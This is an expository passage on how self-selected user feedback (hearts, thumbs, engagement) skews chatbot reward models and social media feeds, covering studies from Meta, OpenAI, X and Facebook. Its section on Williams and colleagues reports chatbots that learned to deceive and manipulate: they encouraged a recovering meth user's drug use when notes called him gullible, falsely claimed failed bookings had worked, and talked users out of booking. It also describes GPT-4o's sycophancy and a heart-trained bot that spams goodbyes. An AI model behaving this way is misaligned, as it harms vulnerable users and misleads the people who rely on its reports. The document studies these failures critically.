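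Two studies from 2026 apply these ideas to chatbots, both with simulated users. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to estimate the share of answers that satisfy users. They counted a chatbot answer as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, and 62% of answers met that threshold. How often the simulated users rated an answer depended on the topic, and unhappy users were up to ten times as likely to rate one as happy users.

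Only 26% of the resulting ratings were thumbs-up. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised the estimate to 38%. That method was almost exact when only the topic affected who responded, but it couldn't correct for unhappy users responding more often within a topic.

We can't tell from the thumbs alone what share of users were happy. Suppose 100 conversations produce 4 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down. Perhaps 80 users were happy and 5% of them responded, while 60% of the 20 unhappy users did. The counts would be the same if only 40 users were happy and 10% of them responded, along with 20% of the 60 unhappy users.

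Morandi and Viswanathan's best model adds the starting assumptions that about 7% of happy users respond and that unhappy users are about 2.5 times as likely to, then lets both figures vary by topic. Its estimate was 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. They say that operators can read the necessary figures off any feedback channel, but this seems wrong, because a dashboard shows how many thumbs-up arrive but not how many happy users stayed silent. The test also favored the model, because 7% was exactly the average response rate for happy users in the simulation.

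Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, trained reward models on whether simulated users copied an answer. Copying suggests that a user liked the answer, but users may also like an answer without copying it, since people often copy facts and rarely copy small talk. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates both the chance that an answer is good and the chance that a satisfied user would copy it. If an answer has a 60% chance of being good, learning that it wasn't copied lowers that chance to 13% when satisfied users copy such answers 90% of the time, but only to 55% when they copy them 20% of the time.

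The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Ordinary weighting barely helped, and it made results worse on HelpSteer. It corrects for different response rates but still treats a missing response as dislike. ImplicitRM did much better, although it left most of the variation in HelpSteer unexplained.

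In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules for who responds, so neither shows how well the corrections would work on real users. Checking that would require requested ratings like Yahoo's. For a chatbot that learns from heart reactions, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users to rate a random sample of answers, including answers that nobody had given a heart.

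## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

Meta trained its assistant, Meta AI, on heart reactions without a random sample of this kind. Users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. Han and colleagues built a reward model from those messages and tested the resulting chatbots on live users.

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because users who gave more hearts tended to keep using the product. Among new users, a first-day heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and people who already like a product may both tap hearts and come back.

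### From one in a thousand to one in ten

The reward model was trained on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the assistant's answer, and a label of 1 if the answer got a heart or 0 if it didn't. The model's score estimates the chance that an answer gets a heart. A million ordinary messages would have included about 1,000 hearts, so Han and colleagues raised the share of hearted answers to 10%, or 100,000.

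The odds of a heart were 1 to 999 in the original traffic and 1 to 9 in the training data, which is 111 times as high. The odds rise by the same factor for every answer, so this doesn't make each person who taps a heart 111 times as influential. Suppose 100,000 people see answer A and another 100,000 see answer B.

| Answer | Hearts | No heart | Heart rate | Rate after oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
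| A | 200 | 99,800 | 0.2% | 18.2% |
| B | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 10.0% |

The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so oversampling adds ln 111, or 4.7, to both answers' scores and leaves the gap between them at 0.69. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives the general rule that oversampling the rare outcome shifts only the constant term of a logistic model, if the model has the right form and the sampling is random within each outcome. A real reward model has only roughly the right form, so oversampling might change some of its mistakes, but it does not favour either answer by itself.

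Oversampling saves computation. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021) prove in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* that the information in such lopsided data depends on the small number of positive cases. A developer can therefore discard most of the messages without hearts and lose little information. Meta used nine negatives per positive, while King and Zeng suggest that researchers who have to pay for each case will rarely want more than two to five.

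The hearts have so much influence because they are rare. In the table, almost no one gave either answer a heart, and A leads because of 100 extra hearts from an audience of 200,000. Someone who never taps hearts counts as a zero for whichever answer they see, so their preferences can't affect which one scores higher.

### When silence counts against an answer

Yahoo's basic recommender ignored songs that a listener hadn't rated. Meta's reward model instead treats a missing heart reaction as a negative label, so a user who loved an answer but didn't tap the heart counts against it as much as a user who hated it.

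These labels are accurate for predicting hearts, but misleading when a developer treats the prediction as a measure of whether people liked the answer. Although Han and colleagues say that hearts are only a practical proxy for satisfaction, the chatbot's training rewards hearts.

The same problem arises with medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones they have missed. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys ways to learn from such data. People often treat every unlabelled case as negative, which the survey calls the "most naive" assumption. The resulting ranking of answers is still correct if every liked answer has the same chance of getting a heart, or if that chance rises with the share of people who like the answer. But the ranking can be wrong if hearts depend on something else, such as whether the conversation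 is ending.

Suppose a user writes that they have had a bad day. One answer asks what happened. It pleases 80% of users, but most of them type a reply, and only 0.1% of those it pleases tap a heart. Another answer offers some kind words and says goodnight. It pleases 50% of users, and 0.4% of those tap a heart. Overall, 0.08% of users tap a heart for the first answer and 0.20% for the second. The reward model therefore learns to prefer the second answer, and more data of the same kind would only make that preference more certain.

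A more cautious approach is to treat unclear feedback as neutral. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' replies to answers, after an AI model sorts those replies into categories. The AI model is instructed to class a reply such as "Okay, next question" as neutral, unless the answer itself was clearly good or bad. This avoids mistaking silence for dislike, but some labels then reflect the AI model's opinion instead of the user's.

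### The live test

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3. They weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3 in all three, and the heart score at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

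| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 with the middle version and 1,280 with the last. The reward model predicted these increases fairly well. On a fixed set of prompts, its average score was 18% higher for the middle version and 33% higher for the last, both within the margin of error of the live results.

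Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the middle version of the chatbot and 16% for the last. Those percentages mean little, because scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no natural zero, but the gaps in score can be converted into preference rates. The last version's gap of 0.25 implies that raters would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time, and the middle version's gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. The loss was therefore modest, at least as measured by the helpfulness reward model.

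The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, though the length of answers barely changed. Both heart-trained versions also ended answers with a follow-up question about half as often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often tapped one as they left. The version with the largest heart weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user typing gibberish.

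Among the ten most common uses, heart rates rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. These uses had also produced the most hearts in the training data.

### More hearts, but from whom?

Because Meta assigned users at random, the test shows that training on hearts caused the increase. It also shows that a rare, voluntary signal can change a product for everyone. Everyone in each group got the same chatbot, including people who had never tapped a heart, so a user who wanted help with a spreadsheet could get a model trained partly on the ends of friendly chats.

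The test does not show that people were more satisfied. The published results cover hearts but not whether users came back, and the earlier correlation suggests that any effect on return would be tiny. If the heart ratio means the share of messages that get a heart, a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% is only 0.028 percentage points. The correlation links each 10-point rise to 8% higher odds of a user returning, so the odds would rise by about 0.02%, even if hearts caused users to return.

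The test also doesn't show whether a few people dominated the training, because Han and colleagues don't report how many hearts each person gave. A thousand hearts could come from a thousand people who gave one each or from fifty people who gave twenty each, and the heart rate would be the same. Self-selection matters in both cases, but the number of hearts per person matters only in the second.

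The missing figures also affect the statistics, which treat every prompt as independent. If each person who gave hearts gave four, the margin of error would double. The 9.7% increase could then easily be due to chance, though the 28% increase could not.

It is also unclear how strongly people felt when they tapped the hearts. The researchers read messages that had received hearts and found encouraging words, pleasant endings and factual answers that seemed correct. By the average-utility standard, a person whose relationship is in trouble may have enough at stake in the reply to justify some extra influence, but a person who taps a heart as a polite goodbye probably doesn't.

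Meta could settle part of this by publishing the share of hearts that came from the people who gave them most often. It could also train a second reward model with each person's hearts given the same total weight, and check whether that model still favoured goodbyes.

### Why the AI characters' team avoided direct optimisation

Nie and colleagues, from the team behind Meta's AI characters, tried a similar approach. They trained models to predict five signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user kept chatting. They concluded that such models are unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because the chatbot could exploit four biases.

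| Bias | How users behave | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | They skip the thumbs-up for an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer | To prefer long answers to clarifying questions |
| Ending bias | They give a thumbs-up at the end, when flattery and good wishes are common | To reward flattery |
| Uneven ratios | The balance of positive and negative labels differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation | To recognise the use instead of judging the answer |
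| Confounding context | They are already pleased or annoyed by earlier turns | To rely on the earlier mood instead of the latest answer |

Nie and colleagues give no figures for these biases, but the Meta AI experiment supports the first two. The chatbots trained on heart reactions asked fewer follow-up questions and said goodbye more often.

In that experiment, the heart model scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. The uneven ratios cast doubt on this result, because the model could achieve much of it by detecting companionship chats, even if it couldn't predict which of two replies to the same message is better.

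Han and colleagues checked whether a model trained on separate conversations can learn to compare answers to the same prompt. They took pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, kept one from each at random, and trained a reward model to predict whether it was the preferred one. Accuracy was only 3% lower than with ordinary training on pairs. But because they chose the answers at random, the prompt did not help predict the label. With hearts, the situation strongly predicts the label, so the check left out the main difficulty.

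All four biases have more to do with when people respond than with who responds. The same user may give a thumbs-up to a farewell but not react to a useful question. Weighting every user equally helps when a few annotators supply most of the labels, but it would leave these biases largely in place.

### Ranking answers with user signals

Nie and colleagues dropped the heart model and used only the thumbs-up and continued-chatting models to help select training examples. For each prompt, a chatbot writes several answers, and the team keeps the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold. The two models contribute additional scores to this ranking. The next version of the chatbot then learns to imitate the selected answers.

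Ranking alone is not safe, since the Meta AI experiment also picked the best of four answers. If a phrase appears in 1% of candidate answers and answers containing it always win, picking the best of four raises its share to about 4%, and further rounds raise it again. The characters' team reduces the risk by treating user signals as secondary and building a new set of selected answers for each version.

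The main reward comes from annotators' choices, which also have limits. In one experiment, three annotators judged how engaging the answers in each pair were. Training improved the reward models' predictions of unanimous judgements, which were right about 71% of the time whether the models had learned only from unanimous pairs or from one random annotator's label on every pair. Training barely improved their predictions of a single annotator's label, which were right only 59% to 60% of the time.

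### The version that failed

The team was also cautious because version 12, released in November 2024, had failed. The table compares it with the versions before and after it. The win rates show how often a reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the previous version's, on conversations with the public and on internal ones. Breadth and depth are changes in engagement during week-long live tests.

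| Version | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Version 12 looked like the best yet on public conversations, but users engaged with it no more often and slightly less deeply. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying the chatbot had learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly with little basis.

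This failure is weaker evidence against user signals than the four biases are, because the win rates come from reward models trained on annotators' preferences, and Nie and colleagues don't say that version 12 optimised user signals directly. The failure suggests that a chatbot can exploit any learned reward if training optimises for it strongly enough.

Their proposed safeguard of keeping win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%, also doesn't fully fit the results. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded 65% on public conversations and did well. Version 12's low win rate on internal conversations was the clearer warning.

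The two measures of engagement also give heavy users different amounts of influence. Breadth is the share of days on which a person used the product, averaged over everyone in the test, so nobody can count for more than someone who used it every day. Depth is a total, such as messages sent, averaged over only the people who were active at all, and one person's total has no fixed limit.

Suppose 90 people send 10 messages each and 10 people send 100 each. Average depth rises by 19% if everyone sends 19% more messages, or if the ten heavy users each go from 100 messages to 136 and nobody else changes. Version 13's gain of 19.4% in depth and 2.1% in breadth could therefore mean that most people found the chatbot a little more engaging, or that a small group found it much more engaging.

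## Learning from a small group of responsive users: simulated chats and GPT-4o

A small group of users can also change how a chatbot treats them without changing the answers most people get. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. Because the users were simulated, the researchers knew who had given each rating. Companies don't disclose this information for real chatbots.

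### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and tested it in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users wanted | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A ticket, room or table, through a booking tool that kept failing | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
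| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | An opinion on a contested issue | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another AI model played each user and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot. When every user rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot began giving them within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

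Real therapy patients wouldn't all reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated patients into "gameable" users, who would give good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others who would not. The chatbot could see notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of users.

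In one example, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users whether a small amount would help him get through his shifts. The chatbot told him to take it when he was described in the notes as treating the therapist's words as absolute truth. When the description was changed to say he was open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot challenged his belief that he needed the drug.

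Using only the most extreme ratings may have given the small group more influence. If the researchers ranked everyone's conversations together, the top sixteenth would be 6.25% of the total, so 2% of users could supply up to 32% of the positive examples. People press real feedback buttons even more rarely, but they also press them for reasons unrelated to an answer's quality. For example, Meta AI's users gave hearts when saying goodbye.

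### Targeting is different from dominance

When a minority dominates, everyone gets the answer the minority prefers. In the therapy experiment, each group got the kind of answer it rated highly, so neither group dominated the other.

Suppose gameable users rate a harmful answer 9 and a good answer 5, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, harmful answers earn a higher average rating only when more than 60% of users are gameable. If it can tell them apart, a harmful answer earns 4 more points than a good one from each gameable user, however few there are. A smaller group provides fewer examples to learn from, but its members still rate the harmful answer higher.

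An unreliable clue to who is gameable is much less useful. If 2% of users are gameable, giving harmful answers to people who show a clue earns better feedback on average only if the clue is more than 73 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A description that appears only in gameable users' notes passes that threshold, but a vague hint would not.

Williams and colleagues tested other clues with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the notes recorded only whether each user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to give harmful advice to the users who liked red. It learned this faster than when the notes described users as gullible, perhaps because that description made its answers more cautious at first. When there were no notes and users' messages differed only subtly, the chatbot struggled to identify gameable users from one message but had no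 trouble after two turns.

In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they continued the conversation. It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, who didn't want such advice. This is closer to dominance, because one group's feedback worsened the answers the other group received.

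Someone with an addiction may give a high rating to advice that harms them. If we still treat ratings as a measure of what is good for people, successful targeting can look ideal by both the equal-vote and average-utility standards, because everyone gets the answer they rate highest.

Targeting is also hard to detect with ordinary tests. After training with 2% gameable users, the therapy chatbot scored about the same as the original model on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them too readily). Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

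All the users in these experiments were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harmful answers. This is a fair argument that targeting could happen, but the simulations can't show how often it does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, became more sycophantic after OpenAI changed how it used feedback in an April 2025 update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

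In its later, fuller account, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changing the weights on two rewards can greatly change how often a chatbot gives each answer. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.35 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. With a tilt strength of 15 and a starting model that gives both answers equally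 often, the chatbot would give the honest answer about 190 times as often as the flattering one under the first split, and the flattering answer about 4.5 times as often as the honest one under the second. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

The new version did well in most of OpenAI's pre-launch tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive user tests, and later called this "the wrong call".

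Those user tests were not fully independent of the training, because they also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If an unusual group of users had given most of the ratings used in training, similar people could have raised the new version's score in the test. Recommender systems have the same problem when developers test them only on ratings that users volunteered.

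OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block launches over behavioural problems even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, after concluding that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It proposed letting some users opt in to testing new models early, too. This could reveal problems sooner, but volunteers may differ from other users, as may people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

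### A small group or a widespread taste?

The incident shows that an update with a new reward based on user feedback can make a chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, and that user tests may be favourable despite the problem. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so the incident does not show that the thumbs reward alone would have caused the problem.

It also doesn't show that a small group dominated the training. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown of who clicked.

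Targeting alone is an unlikely explanation, since the change was obvious enough to cause a large backlash. Some users may still have experienced more sycophancy than others. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made it worse, but had no evidence that this was true in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Placing a profile of the user just before their message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Memory can therefore make answers more sycophantic even if no group of users has trained the model to treat them differently.

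The broad change could have come from a small group of users who strongly like flattery or from most users liking it mildly. Suppose 10,000 people each see one answer from the old version, another 10,000 see one from the new version, and the number of thumbs-up rises from 100 to 150. Everyone's chance of clicking may have risen from 1% to 1.5%. Or 2% of users may have gone from a 1% chance to a 26% chance while everyone else stayed at 1%, which would give the same total. Some of the people who didn't click may even dislike the new version.

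### How widely people like agreement

There is direct evidence that many people like being agreed with. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 American adults to discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best.

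Everyone in this experiment made one choice, so nobody gained influence by clicking more often or feeling more strongly. The majority was narrow, given a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the result suggests that more than a few unusual users prefer agreement.

Average ratings are weaker evidence of how widespread this taste is. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. People rated the answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale when the chatbot took their side. That average could arise if almost everyone gave about half a point more, or if 8% of people gave six points more. None of the personal traits measured significantly changed the preference, but a small group with strong tastes need not share any of those traits. The chatbot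 that didn't take the user's side also disapproved of their behaviour, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism.

More agreement doesn't always make people happier with a chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned about 400 people to use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

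*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit. People's ratings improved as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the answers became sycophantic. This could explain how users' clicks might favour agreement even though the finished chatbot annoyed many people. If a reward model learns to favour agreement from mostly mild answers, it may keep giving higher scores to more agreeable answers past the point where people like them.

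The preference also varies in strength between sources of feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column covers invalid claims about morals or relationships, where the chatbot should usually disagree.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
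|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Self-selection might help explain why Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with invalid claims so much more than the others did. But it can't be the only reason people favour agreement, because Anthropic's paid crowdworkers had the largest gap overall. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as suggesting that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answers, as both Arena voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

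Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these mostly small gaps weaken the idea that models learn flattery from human feedback because annotators generally prefer agreement. But training magnifies small preferences. In Chatbot Arena, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time. At the same tilt strength of 15, the trained chatbot would give the agreeable answer more than 200 times as often as a less agreeable but otherwise equal one. Other rewards would normally counteract some of this effect, but OpenAI believes that its update weakened the most important one.

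A widespread preference for agreement seems the better-supported explanation, because experiments have found such a preference and nobody has published evidence that an intense minority drove the GPT-4o update. Both could still have contributed if most users liked some agreement and those who clicked most often liked it more.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful test would be to have a random sample of ChatGPT users, including people who never click thumbs up or down, compare answers from the April version and the earlier one without knowing which was which. If the people who never click preferred the April answers about as often as frequent clickers did, this would support the widespread-taste explanation. If only the frequent clickers preferred them, this would suggest that self-selection had distorted the feedback. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference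 of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. OpenAI could also ask the same people again a few weeks later, in case flattery pleases people at first but later irritates them.

OpenAI could check the busiest users' influence the same way Meta could with hearts, by counting their share of the clicks and training a second reward model that weights each user equally. A high share alone wouldn't prove that those users changed the result, because they might want the same answers as everyone else.

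To separate the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other changes, OpenAI would need several versions of the chatbot. One could include everything in the April update except the thumbs reward, and another could add only that reward to the earlier version. To look for targeting, OpenAI could send each version the same messages with different stored memories and compare the answers.

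## Twitter's feed: ranking by engagement

OpenAI has not said how much weight its thumbs reward had, but Twitter has published the equivalent weights for its feed. In 2023, a few months before it became X, the company released code that helps decide which posts each user sees. The feed learns mainly from engagement, such as likes, shares and replies.

### How the feed scores a post

For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of about ten actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or opening its author's profile. A formula then multiplies each predicted chance by a fixed weight and adds the results. Posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed.

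Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Social Media Today lists a further weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. The table applies these four weights to two invented posts, a friend's holiday photo and a political insult.

| Action | Weight | Chance for the photo | Points | Chance for the insult | Points |
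|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.05% | 0.038 | 0.3% | 0.225 |
| Total | | | 0.165 | | 0.650 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the insult scores almost four times as high. A reply adds the same number of points to a post's score whether it is furious or friendly.

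The full formula also subtracted points if the user was likely to react badly, for example by marking a post as "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that such reactions had a high weight, and describes this as useful because it lets people teach the feed what they don't want. Twitter also adjusted the numbers. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, counted a reply as 27 retweets, so the company may have halved the weight of replies when it updated the list.

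### What X had changed by 2026

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that in January 2026 X announced a ranking model built on the architecture of Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026).

Social Media Today gives the August weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. A report counts for −234 and a tap on "not interested" for −43. Based on likes, reposts and replies alone, the photo would score 0.085 and the insult 0.170, so the insult would score twice as high as the photo, down from almost four times as high. The two posts would tie if the user were 0.2 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on the insult than on the photo.

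*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Some users were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. The model makes about sixty such predictions per post. Rare actions get larger weights partly because their predicted chances would otherwise be too small to matter.

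X also limits how much of a feed one author can fill. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep at least 25%. This restrains people who post often, but it doesn't limit how much the model learns from users who react often.

The weights keep changing. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72. X had also begun labelling posts that fish for replies, with the stated aim of not counting their predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that this was already in effect.

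The published weights show how much a predicted reply counts in the ranking, but not whose replies the model was trained on. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* argues that populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions, so the new model can learn to favour them without anyone writing that preference into the code. This is plausible, but the weights alone can't confirm it.

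### Facebook's emoji reactions

Facebook is another example of a company deciding how much strong feelings should count. In 2017, its ranking formula began to count each emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as five likes. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report based on internal documents, Facebook reasoned that a reaction took an extra step and suggested that the post had made a greater emotional impression.

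This resembles the scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which counts one "much better" label as three "slightly better" ones. But a "much better" label shows which answer the rater prefers, while an angry reaction may mean that the user dislikes the post. Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the reaction to show dislike, although doing so would make Facebook show them more posts like the ones they disliked.

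Reason (2021) argued that the headlines overstated the role of anger, because "love" had the same weight as "angry" and people used it about 25 times as often. A 2020 document listed weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. With each love or angry reaction worth five likes, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons.

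The objection is fair for the feed as a whole, but Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation and toxic posts. A post with 100 likes and 100 angry reactions would have earned 600 points, three times as many as a post with 200 likes.

Facebook cut the value of a reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. That September, it cut the value of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. The company adjusted other signals at the same time, so the change to "angry" may not explain all of the drop.

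### The audit: two feeds for the same person

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how Twitter's formula changed people's feeds. They studied 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Many took part more than once over two weeks in February 2023, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

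For each pair, a browser extension recorded the first ten posts in the participant's normal feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the participant's chronological feed, which Twitter builds from the accounts a person follows. Participants then judged all the posts in random order. They said what emotions each author expressed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

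| Measure | Chronological feed | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts expressing anger | 18.4% | 26.0% |
| Political posts expressing anger | 52.2% | 62.3% |
| Political posts hostile to the other side | 36.7% | 44.1% |
| Political posts that made readers feel worse about their opponents | 33.9% | 38.1% |
| Posts readers wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| Political posts readers wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
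| Political posts readers did not want | 16.2% | 22.0% |

The two feeds contained about the same amount of politics, so political content does not explain why the engagement feed was angrier. Readers might have misjudged how a post's author felt, but the researchers got similar results when they asked GPT-4 to label the posts.

Overall, people wanted slightly more of the posts in the engagement feed, but they were less likely to want the political posts it selected. One reason may be that the feed showed left-leaning users, who made up 77% of the sample, more posts from the other side. Right-leaning posts rose from 8% to 16% of the political content these users saw.

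The chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, so it is not a neutral baseline. Posts from the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and only 14 times in the engagement feeds. Some of the added anger in the engagement feeds may therefore come from showing fewer news headlines, which tend to have a flat tone.

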